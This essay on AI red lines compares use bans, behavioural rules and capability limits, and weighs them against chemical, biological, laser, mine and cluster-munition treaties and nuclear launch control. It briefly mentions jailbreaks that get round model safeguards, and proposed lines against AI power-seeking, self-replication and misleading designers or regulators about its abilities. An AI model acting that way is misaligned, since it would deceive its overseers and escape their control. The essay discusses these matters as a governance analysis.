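# AI prohibitions that mix uses and capabilities: nuclear launch, autonomous weapons, impersonation and manipulation

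## What a rule on AI can forbid: a use, a behaviour or a capability

An AI prohibition forbids something involving artificial intelligence outright, whereas ordinary regulation would allow it under conditions. Campaigners call the strictest prohibitions red lines, meaning that they should hold without exceptions, whatever the costs and benefits. Current proposals would forbid states from letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, armies from fielding weapons that select and attack people on their own, and companies from offering AI that passes for a human being, manipulates large populations, or generates sexual images of children or real people. Each of these bans depends partly on what people do with a system and partly on what the system can do, or what its makers built it to do. A ban that combines the two may be stronger than a ban of either kind alone, but it may also have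 the problems of both.

Impersonation shows how hard it is to keep uses and behaviours apart. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours, and lists impersonation under both. The rule on use forbids people to direct a system to mimic someone's voice, face or writing, even if the system is able to, because that enables fraud, manipulation and damage to reputations. The rule on behaviour forbids the system itself to claim to be a real person, suggest that it has a body, or present itself as being there in the user's surroundings, whatever the user asks for.

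The two entries overlap but don't cover all the same cases. A fraudster who clones a man's voice to ring the man's parents for money breaks the use ban. A customer-service chatbot that tells a caller it is a woman called Anna breaks only the behavioural rule if no person told it to say so. If a company instructs its chatbot to deny being a machine and the chatbot obeys, the company has broken the use ban and the developer has broken the behavioural rule. A voice-cloning model that sits unused on a server breaks neither, though a lawmaker could write a third rule forbidding any model that can clone voices.

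### Three kinds of rule

A use ban forbids people or organisations to apply AI for a given purpose or in a given setting, whatever else the system could do. Social scoring is a clear example. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) describes it as some governments' practice of giving citizens a secret score for how well they comply with official norms, and the European Union's AI Act forbids it. A ministry could build such a score with the same statistical tools that a bank uses to price loans. A pure use ban would bind the ministry, and whoever wrote the tools would not have broken it.

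A behavioural rule forbids a system from ever acting in a given way, even when a user instructs it to. The OECD.AI post gives the example of a system that refuses every request for help in turning biology into a weapon, however the request is worded. The developer bears the duty, even though the rule is addressed to the system, because a court cannot fine a model. The developer must build the system to follow the rule and show that it continues to do so.

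A capability limit is a rule that applies because of what a system can do, whether or not anyone has used it for that. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists, several of them from China and the United States, issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. One of its red lines is that no AI system "should be able to" carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Again the developer must obey, but the breach happens earlier, when training produces the ability.

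Small differences in wording can change a rule from one kind to another. Under the same statement's line on power-seeking, no system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly. This is a behavioural rule, because a system that could take such actions but never does complies with it. The campaign page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal to governments, does not keep these kinds separate. It explains AI behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capabilities. Its list of behaviours includes developing systems "capable of" replicating themselves, which is a capability, and the uncontrolled release of hacking agents, which is something a person does.

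The three kinds of rule differ in how they treat a model that has enough knowledge of biology to help with a weapon but reliably refuses to. The model complies with a rule on behaviour. It violates a limit on capability, because it still contains the knowledge, and someone might be able to extract it by retraining the model to stop refusing. A ban on use doesn't apply until a person obtains the help and does something with it.

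### What each kind is usually credited with

Use bans are attractive because lawyers already know how to write them. They name an act, a person who commits it and a penalty. Many proposed red lines also rest on existing duties. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a statement by the human rights organisation Global Partners, argues that red lines create no new obligations and only apply existing human rights law to AI, since that law already restricts practices nobody can show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The UN human rights office reasoned the same way in 2021, when it recommended an express ban on AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). Use bans also leave the technology available for other purposes, so a ban on social scoring does not affect a hospital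 that uses similar software.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and eight other members of an expert council observe in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) that rules on use, like other rules on human conduct, typically work after the event, by punishing violations. That is tolerable when someone can compensate for the harm, but a poor fit when nobody can undo it. Intent is also hard to establish. The same footage of a city square can be used to study traffic or to list who attended a demonstration, and an investigator who sees only the cameras and the software will not know which.

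Some of the precedents that advocates cite for use bans are closer to capability limits. Randolph and Rotenberg mention that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and that the Food and Drug Administration banned powdered gloves because they risked illness or injury to people exposed to them. In both cases the regulator removed an object from the market, regardless of what buyers intended to do with it. Banning lawn darts also worked because they have very few uses beyond the game, unlike a general-purpose AI model, which has thousands.

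Global Partners reserve red lines for harms "inherent to a system's purpose", where no safeguard is enough. A ban based on purpose falls between banning an act and banning an object. A system built to score citizens has that purpose before any ministry switches it on, so the ban can apply at the design stage without outlawing every tool that could score them. Drafters of weapons treaties use a similar technique, the general purpose criterion, which bans a whole class of things except where someone holds them for permitted purposes.

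Capability limits have the advantage that a developer or regulator can test for them before release, without waiting for a victim or guessing at anyone's motives. IDAIS put the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof. Companies have written similar rules for themselves. As the campaign page quoted it in mid-2026, OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to "halt further development" of any model above a critical level of hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. This duty depends only on the model's ability, but it falls short of a permanent ban.

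The first difficulty with banning a capability is setting the threshold. Another IDAIS red line is that no system should "substantially increase" the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction, but a model that greatly helps a bright amateur may add nothing for a state laboratory. Russell and colleagues concede that, in their own version of this line, what counts as effective advice depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking, neither of which is a property of the model. Tests can also miss a model's abilities, and the last IDAIS red line addresses the risk that a system might help cause this. It says that no AI system should be able to make its designers or regulators consistently misunderstand how likely or how able it is to cross the other lines. If a system can do that, a clean result on the other lines is little evidence that it complies with them.

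A strict limit on a capability also restricts harmless systems that have it. For example, a program that finds flaws in software is useful both to intruders and to the people who patch the software, and the limit would keep it from both.

Rules on behaviour seem to avoid the problems of banning a use or a capability. The model keeps knowledge that some people may legitimately need, and the developer restricts what it outputs. Compliance can be tested before release, and establishing a breach does not require proving what a user intended. Russell and colleagues therefore think that regulators could enforce such rules partly through design requirements in advance and partly through penalties afterwards, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

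The OECD.AI post goes further and asks developers to show with high confidence, before deployment, that a system will not cross the line for essentially any input a person could give it. A low average error rate is not enough, because people search hard for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Even if a failure turns up only once in a million random tests, an attacker may find the prompt that causes it and share it. Developers of today's large language models would have to meet this standard, and the post's answer is "probably they cannot", for two reasons. The models are too opaque for anyone to trace why they produce a given output. And if someone did manage to analyse one, the analysis would probably show that it does cross the line, because these models learn by imitating human text and humans do many unsafe things, including claiming to be human.

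The paper does not regard this as an objection. It compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator must demonstrate an extremely low probability of failure before starting the reactor, and the regulator does not relax the limit even if the operator does not yet know how to meet it. The paper argues that the appropriate level of safety depends on how much protection people need and has little to do with what developers can currently achieve.

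Russell and colleagues' account of where a safety standard should come from seems right, but it has a consequence they leave in the background. If no language model can meet the standard, the rule "never claim to be human" in its strict form is a ban on language models, and a government that adopted it would have to withdraw every chatbot or quietly accept weaker proof. Some governments might consider withdrawing every chatbot to prevent help with biological weapons, but hardly any would do so to stop a chatbot from calling itself Anna. The standard of proof therefore has to vary with the harm, as Russell and colleagues suggest, but varying it already involves some of the balancing that red lines are supposed to exclude.

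### Drawing a line that someone can test

Russell and colleagues ask for three properties in a red line. It should be clear, so that the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. Crossing it should be obviously unacceptable, so that any violation is a severe harm and plainly falls outside what societies accept. It should also be universal, applying in the same way across contexts, countries and times. They add that compliance should be demanding. A line that a developer can satisfy with a simple output filter will not improve safety engineering.

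They then consider nine candidate lines, without endorsing any of them as regulation, and admit that several fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction fails on clarity, for the reason given above. Defamation and discrimination fail on universality, because the law on both differs between jurisdictions. The ban on physical attacks on humans has a bracketed exception, "(possibly)", for authorised military use within the laws of war, so it also varies by context. Self-replication meets the criteria much better, because whether a program has copied itself without permission can be determined from the program and its instructions, without asking what the copy was for.

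The OECD.AI post describes a method for making vague lines precise. Policymakers, regulators and experts first identify conduct that is definitely acceptable, and then conduct that is definitely not. They narrow the grey area between the two from both sides by working through particular cases until what remains is negligible. Once the line is precise enough to test against, the developer must prove that its system does not cross it, and must redesign the system if the proof fails.

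The post's worked example is power-seeking. It is unclear whether an AI system "unduly" increases its influence when it answers a question persuasively, or when it obtains more computing power to finish a harmless job for its user. The post suggests replacing the vague phrase with something like "an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future", or adding a list of special cases. The first suggestion only partly helps, because "substantially" is also vague and the new wording would cover an agent that rents a larger server because its user asked it to. The list of special cases is duller but probably more useful.

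The method also has an important limit for mixed bans. It narrows a grey area only when the good and bad cases differ in something an examiner can observe in the system, and sometimes they don't. An actor who has lost his voice to illness and a fraudster may both want a clone of that voice, and they would use the same model on the same recordings to produce the same sound. Studying more outputs can't separate the two cases, so the drafters have to make the rule depend on facts outside the system as well, such as whose voice it is, whether that person consented and whether the listener knows it is a clone.

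### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to reach international agreement on such lines is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at a high-level United Nations meeting on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported support from more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations. The individuals included ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By mid-2026 the campaign reported support from over 300 individuals and 90 organisations.

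The appeal urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, operational and with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but does not specify any. The organisers endorse no particular lines and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, though their page gives examples. Under "uses" it lists nuclear command and control, lethal autonomous weapons, human impersonation, child sexual abuse material, and large-scale persuasion beyond human ability.

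The organisers also suggested that states might endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. In July, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva could produce a document setting out clear and verifiable lines. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming the lines and inviting negotiations, or willing states would issue a ministerial statement launching negotiations on a treaty. Even if states followed this plan, they would only be starting negotiations by then and would not yet have the operational agreement that the appeal called for.

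As of December 2026 governments have not agreed on red lines for AI. The Delhi summit led to a New Delhi Declaration (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2026), but Global Partners warned afterwards that AI governance was drifting into a void. At the Geneva Dialogue the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced a child safety pledge, a network and a fund for building AI capacity, and an initiative on environmental transparency. Hickok and colleagues list these measures but mention no agreed red lines. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling on governments to agree on some, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026).

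Two events later that month show the political difficulty. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of the most advanced models, and 22 political leaders endorsed it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, and that it refers to "capability thresholds" without specifying any. The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported.

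On 9 November, participants in a meeting convened by President Macron of France settled on three priorities: independent evaluation of advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. The list, reported in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), includes no prohibition, although Macron had said in an interview that AI uses that endanger children should be banned. The French communiqué also had no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The separate Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. Two days later, at a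 summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, which sets a deadline nearly a year after the campaign's. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described the summit's closing declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. To the extent that governments agreed, they agreed on testing, common standards and incident reports. These are most of what a capability limit would need to work, but governments did not specify the limit itself.

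The campaign is encouraged that the same six areas kept coming up independently in its workshops: help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and the safety of children. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants had probably read the same proposals, and naming an area is much easier than agreeing on what to forbid within it. The list does suggest that drafting will be hardest for the last three areas, where a rule can hardly avoid mentioning both the system and what someone does with it.

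### Mixed bans and four tests

A ban of that sort is a hybrid prohibition, meaning its wording depends both on how people use AI and on what the system can do or its makers built it to do. The campaign's unusually explicit example on persuasion would prohibit deploying systems whose persuasive ability demonstrably exceeds that of human experts "and that are used to manipulate large populations simultaneously".

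Because "and" joins the two conditions, a regulator would have to prove both. A consultancy that swung an election with a mediocre chatbot and a lot of money would escape the ban, since its system was no better than a human expert. So would a laboratory that built an extremely persuasive model but never deployed it. The advantage is that a health service could use the same model, openly and honestly, to persuade people to stop smoking. The drawback is that someone must decide which experts a system has to outperform and by how much, someone must also establish manipulation, and there is no breach until both conditions are met. If the rule used "or" instead, either condition would be enough, so the ban would apply earlier and to more systems, including many harmless ones.

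So there is no general answer to whether a mixed ban inherits the strengths of its parents or their weaknesses. It depends on how the drafters join the two halves, and on which half an outsider can check. Four questions help to find out for any particular ban:

1. What is the trigger, that is, the fact someone must establish before the prohibition counts as broken?
2. Who must obey: the developer, the company or state that deploys the system, or the person using it?
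3. When can anyone see a breach? It may be visible in a test before release, or only once the harm has happened.
4. What is the lawful counterpart, the permitted system that is technically the same as the forbidden one, or nearly so?

Of the two entries on impersonation, the use ban applies when a person directs a system to mimic someone. That person must obey the ban, and a breach usually comes to light when a victim complains. An actor who has lost his voice could lawfully use the identical voice model. The behavioural rule applies when the system itself claims to be human. The developer must obey it, and a tester can check for a breach before release by asking the chatbot what it is. A chatbot built on the same model is lawful if it answers truthfully. An inspector could tell the two chatbots apart in an afternoon, at least when nobody is trying to make them lie, but inspecting the voice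 model would not show whether its use was lawful, because the model is the same in both cases.

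## How earlier weapons treaties combined purpose and design

Long before voice cloning, arms control negotiators faced the problem that identical voice models pose, which is that examining an item may not reveal its intended use. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but it also killed soldiers in the First World War, and testing a cylinder of it does not show which use its owner intends. Between 1972 and 2008, states concluded five treaties that had to address this kind of problem. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons ban materials according to the holder's purpose, while those on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions ban weapons according to how they were designed. All five are hybrid prohibitions in substance, and some have been in force for decades.

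### Chemical weapons: a ban on purposes, checked with lists

Article II of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical by what it can do, as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Banning everything that fits this definition would shut down much of the chemical industry. The treaty therefore uses a general purpose criterion, under which toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception holds only while "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes" (text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, which administers the treaty).

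The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful ends; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. Police may therefore fire tear gas at rioters, but soldiers may not use the same canister as a method of warfare. NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, places this prohibition in Article I.

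The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the permitted purposes for toxic chemicals but not the forbidden ones, so a newly invented poison is a chemical weapon from the start unless its holder has a permitted reason to keep it. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, regards this as the main reason the treaty can stay relevant, since it covers weapons unknown during the negotiations.

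The phrase about types and quantities lets inspectors infer intention, at least partly, from what a laboratory holds. A laboratory may hold a nerve agent to test gas masks, which is a protective purpose. That purpose could explain a few grams but not several tonnes. An inspector who knows the amount can therefore reject an implausible explanation without other evidence of what the laboratory intends.

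Inspectors need declarations to know the amounts, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 is the most restricted. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that have weapons applications but also considerable peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers those in wide commercial use. Governments declare their relevant plants and stocks, and inspectors visit and compare what they find with the declaration and the stated purpose.

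The treaty also sets numerical thresholds for factories. A plant counts as a chemical weapons production facility if anyone has designed, built or used it since 1946 for the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical. The same applies to any other chemical that is suited to weapons and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt, as are declared and inspected plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product and makes up no more than 3 per cent of the output. Capacity normally means the plant's output in test runs under the best conditions. Because the definition says "designed, built or used", it also covers a factory built to make fertiliser and later converted to make nerve agent.

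The schedules are much narrower than the ban. Dando (2023), in a statement for a coalition of non-governmental organisations, pointed out that they reflect the weapons programmes of the twentieth century and that inspectors concentrate on them. He asked governments to set up a group to work out how to apply the "types and quantities" principle, thirty years after they had agreed on it. His request suggests that the principle is better established in law than in inspection practice.

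The novichok case shows that a treaty can prohibit the use of a chemical before its lists include it. In March 2018 someone used a novichok, a type of nerve agent, in the United Kingdom. The treaty's members agreed to add these agents to its schedules only in November 2019, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The attack was already a breach, since nobody could claim a permitted purpose for it, but for those twenty months the agents were missing from the schedules, which governments use to determine what to declare. UNIDIR leaves open whether the amendment solved the underlying compliance problem or only masked it for a while. Listing whole families of related chemicals can make such gaps rarer, and the OPCW describes this as a way to control substances without naming every one.

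Inspections have not stopped determined violators either. EUNPDC's *Chemical Weapons*, a teaching unit from a European network of research institutes, calls the treaty the strongest ban in force on chemical weapons. It also records the use of these weapons in assassinations and, from 2013, in the Syrian civil war, where investigators attributed attacks to government forces.

### Biological weapons: the same test without inspectors

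The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has almost the same wording. It bans microbes and toxins if their type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as quoted in a US government comparison of the two treaties. It also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 member states.

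The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for on-site inspections. Britain's original draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, and the Soviet Union violated the treaty from the day it came into force in 1975.

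Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the Soviet biological weapons programme, spread over three ministries and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation created for the programme. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* puts the usual estimates of its workforce at between 25,000 and 60,000. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. This is an example of breakout, a quick move from a permitted system to a forbidden one. A rule about quantities in stock would miss a standby plant, because the plant need not contain any weapons when an inspector arrives.

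Western governments got their proof of the programme from defectors. The director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain in October 1989, and over the next two years American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew of it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, under American pressure, and that September Russia agreed to let foreigners into its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on access until they collapsed in 1996.

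The Soviet leaders chose to expand their biological weapons program before they signed the treaty, so the lack of inspectors does not fully explain it. If the treaty had included inspections, they might have refused to sign or hidden the work better. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports, from the standard history of the subject, that their reasons for wanting the weapons are still unclear. Biology is also harder to inspect than chemistry, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small, legal sample.

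Leitenberg's account contains a better comparison, between sites in one country under one treaty. American and European aid programmes helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which gave outsiders access and assurance that the work there had become legitimate. Three defence ministry laboratories stayed closed, and in 2014 Leitenberg could see no way of knowing what went on in them. The same purpose test applied at all of these sites, so the difference in assurance came from access.

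Without inspections, a state that obeys a treaty also has difficulty proving that it does. After 1969, American agencies ran a double agent who falsely told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, and they kept this up until 1971. Leitenberg doubts that the story influenced Soviet decisions, but if Soviet officials had believed it, the treaty would have given Washington no procedure for proving them wrong.

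### Blinding lasers: what a weapon is for

In 1995 states added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the framework treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an insider's account of the drafting. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban.

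The early drafts banned certain uses of lasers. Sweden proposed to forbid using them against people with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging their sight. But armies already relied on lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Germany suggested forbidding orders to use lasers for the purpose of blinding. Some delegations replied that intent is hard to prove, and China objected that the ban would not cover a soldier acting on his own initiative.

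So the negotiators based the main prohibition on what the weapon was designed to do rather than on what the soldier intended. The final text bans the use of any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is its only combat function or one of several. It spells out both cases because delegations could not agree on what "specifically" meant. France read it as "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by adding a range-finder. Britain preferred "primarily", and the United States thought it enough if blinding was one function among several. The ICRC insisted on writing the American reading into the text.

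The protocol permits range-finders, target markers and lasers that disable optical equipment, along with any incidental blinding during legitimate use. States must take feasible precautions against such injuries, such as training. The exception for lasers used against optics weakens the ban, because a beam aimed at a pair of binoculars leaves them undamaged but blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call that blinding incidental. She also notes that a laser that only dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one, so the beam's properties alone don't distinguish a permitted dazzler from a forbidden weapon.

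No delegate proposed a technical description of the forbidden laser. The protocol bans its use and transfer, and has no inspectors. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time for. The production ban and a modest Austrian clause on consulting about compliance were both dropped.

Evidence of what a laser was designed to do must therefore come from documents, and two products from 1995 show how much their wording matters. The Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser and said that one of its major applications was to injure or dizzy the eyes of enemy soldiers. The American Laser Countermeasure System, mounted on a rifle, could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away, but its makers described its primary objective as detecting and jamming optical equipment. The American description comes close to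 fitting the exception, while Norinco's is almost an admission of a breach, though a competent lawyer could easily have reworded it.

The only number in the protocol is its threshold for permanent blindness. Delegates wanted a figure so that violations could be established, and one of them added that weapons designers needed it too. The delegates chose a visual acuity of 20/200 on the Snellen scale, which means seeing at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200. A leading specialist had told them that this was the wrong measure, because the scale measures how blurred a person's sight is and lasers destroy patches of the retina. They kept it because it was the only internationally recognised scale.

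The early results were good, even though on paper this looks like a hybrid with the weaknesses of both halves. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* recalls that in January 1995 the American delegate had opposed any protocol because it would cause trouble for legitimate lasers. On 5 October, the day of the last negotiating session, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the rifle-mounted programme, although the exception for optics might have protected it. There were signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser as well. Doswald-Beck was writing only months later and had worked for the ban, so this is evidence only of a promising start. It suggests that governments can obey the spirit of a loosely worded ban when they have decided that they don't want the weapon.

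### Mines and cluster munitions: what an inspector can see

The Mine Ban Treaty (1997) also relies on the word "designed", but in a more physical sense. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and that will kill, injure or disable somebody. The ICRC's guide to the treaty explains that a mine differs from most weapons, which a soldier aims and fires, because the victim sets it off. A specialist can tell from the fuse whether a mine works this way, without evidence of what the manufacturer intended.

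The definition does not cover mines that a soldier fires by remote command, such as the American Claymore. If the soldier attaches a tripwire to the same Claymore, the victim sets it off, which is what the treaty forbids. It is debatable whether the mine was "designed" to work that way. Canada's parliament closed this loophole at home with the *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act*, which covers any mine "designed, altered or intended" to be set off by its victim and "capable of" injuring someone. Anyone drafting rules for software would do well to include the word "altered", because software is even easier to alter than a mine.

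Anti-vehicle mines are also lawful, even when fitted with an anti-handling device, a booby trap that kills people who tamper with the mine. The treaty defines such a device as one that reacts to deliberate interference. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* records that campaigners have argued since the negotiations ended that, under the treaty's definitions, a vehicle mine so sensitive that a passer-by can set it off by accident is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it.

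Members report every year how many mines they hold, by type, quantity and, if possible, lot number, and provide colour photographs and details of the fuses. They must destroy their stocks within four years, except for the minimum number absolutely necessary for training in detection and clearance. This exception adds a small purpose test to a ban based on design, and limiting and reporting the numbers makes it harder to abuse. If doubts remain, a majority of members can vote to send up to nine experts, with at least 72 hours' notice. The country concerned must let them into relevant sites, though it may protect sensitive equipment.

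The treaty on cluster munitions goes further into engineering. These weapons scatter small bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area, and many fail to explode until a civilian touches them. The text that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) adopted bans conventional munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. It then exempts a munition that has all five of these features:

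- fewer than ten submunitions
- more than four kilograms of weight in each submunition
- the ability of each submunition to detect and engage a single target
- an electronic mechanism in each that destroys it
- an electronic feature in each that makes it inoperable, for instance when a battery runs out

Riordan, a New Zealand military judge, explains in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an introductory note for the United Nations, that the exemption is for advanced weapons that sense and destroy armoured vehicles. The ability to find a target therefore helps make a munition lawful under the convention, but in the autonomous weapons talks it is a reason for concern.

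States that wanted to keep their cluster munitions had proposed a different test, a failure rate below one per cent. Opponents answered that manufacturers measure such rates in perfect conditions, while in war submunitions get caught in trees or land on soft ground and roofs. Israel's 2006 conflict with Hezbollah left up to four million submunitions in Lebanon, and Riordan thinks that this discredited the supposed reliability standards. The negotiators settled instead on features that can be counted and weighed. A limit on AI capability that depends on test scores is open to the same objection as the failure rate, because a laboratory result may not predict performance in the field.

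Members of this treaty also report their stocks by type, quantity and, where possible, lot number, and must destroy them within eight years. They can demand that another member explain itself within 28 days, but the treaty does not provide for expert missions like those in the Mine Ban Treaty. But use is hard to hide because unexploded submunitions stay on the ground.

### Does purpose wording last, and is design wording easier to check?

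The five treaties only partly support the common view that drafters have to choose between purpose and design. According to this view, wording about purpose lasts longer because it doesn't mention any technology, and wording about design is easier to check because an inspector can see the object.

The chemical treaty covered novichoks without amendment, which is good evidence that purpose wording lasts. But the definition of a mine should last too, because it depends on who sets off the explosion, and a mine with a new kind of sensor would still be a mine. Design wording becomes outdated when it mentions particular components or figures. A munition with nine submunitions could meet all five conditions and still do unforeseen harm. The members would then need a two-thirds vote to change the text, and the change would bind only those who accepted it.

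The cluster treaty limits this danger by putting most of its numerical limits in the exemption. A new kind of cluster munition is illegal unless it has all five features, much as a new poison is illegal unless its holder has a permitted purpose. Both treaties ban broadly and exempt narrowly, which seems to contribute more to their durability than the choice between purpose and design. However, this approach also bans harmless inventions until someone extends the exemption to cover them.

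The claim about checking holds for mines and cluster munitions but fails for lasers. "Specifically designed to blind" is worded as a design test, but an outsider has to establish the designer's aim, and the protocol gives nobody the right to investigate it. The chemical treaty has a purpose test, yet compliance is much easier to check because the treaty ties purpose to amounts and provides for inspectors to measure them. The biological treaty has nearly the same test but no inspectors. Checking compliance therefore depends on having something measurable linked to the forbidden purpose and someone with the right to measure it.

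### Counting weapons and counting software

The comparison with AI is weaker here because these weapons are physical objects. Making a tonne of nerve agent requires a plant with pipes, a workforce and a maximum output. A mine has a lot number, and an official can watch it being permanently destroyed. Converting ten thousand Claymores to tripwire detonation requires people to handle each one.

Software has none of these properties. An owner can delete a model in front of witnesses and keep a hidden copy. "Types and quantities" has no obvious equivalent either, because one copy is enough for any purpose, good or bad, and an inspector can't tell which from its size. An update can turn a permitted system into a forbidden one on every machine at once, with no visible sign, and another update can reverse the change before an inspector arrives. The chips and data centres that train the largest models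 can be counted, which is of some use in checking AI systems, but a finished model may run on much less hardware than its training needed.

The biological weapons treaty is therefore the closest precedent of the five. Microbes also multiply from a sample small enough to fit in a pocket, the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and a factory can be ready to make weapons for years without containing anything illegal. The treaty's best-documented violation went on for about fifteen years before a defector gave Western governments the details.

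## Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons

Many of the governments that would have to obey a ban on AI in nuclear launch have already endorsed its basic principle. The United States, Britain, France, China, Russia and India have all declared, in different words, that people must control the use of nuclear weapons. Diplomats usually call this keeping a "human in the loop". The phrase covers three prohibitions that differ a good deal:

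- **A ban on AI orders:** no AI system may decide to launch nuclear weapons.
- **A ban on automatic execution:** no AI system may carry out a launch unless people take deliberate steps to make it happen.
- **A ban on AI advice:** no AI system may shape the warnings, assessments or options on which leaders decide.

Suppose software detects incoming missiles, recommends a response to a president and fires the country's own missiles as soon as the president agrees. A ban on AI ordering a launch would allow this, because a person decided. A ban on automatic execution would prohibit it, because officers would have to turn keys or enter codes after the president agreed. Even if officers carried out the launch, the system would still violate a ban on AI advice, because the president acted on what the software displayed.

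A ban on AI orders would cover one decision by a handful of people, and a ban on automatic execution would cover a chain of steps that engineers could list. A ban on AI advice is the hardest of the three to define, and governments have promised the least on it. It would cover everything that reaches a leader through nuclear command and control, the network of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a launch. The drafters would have to decide whether advice includes a program that removes noise from satellite images, or one that translates an intercepted telephone call.

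### What governments have promised

France, Britain and the United States made the most far-reaching promise in a paper they submitted in August 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which also recognises Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The three countries committed to keeping humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The text appears in the notes to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association (Kimball, 2026).

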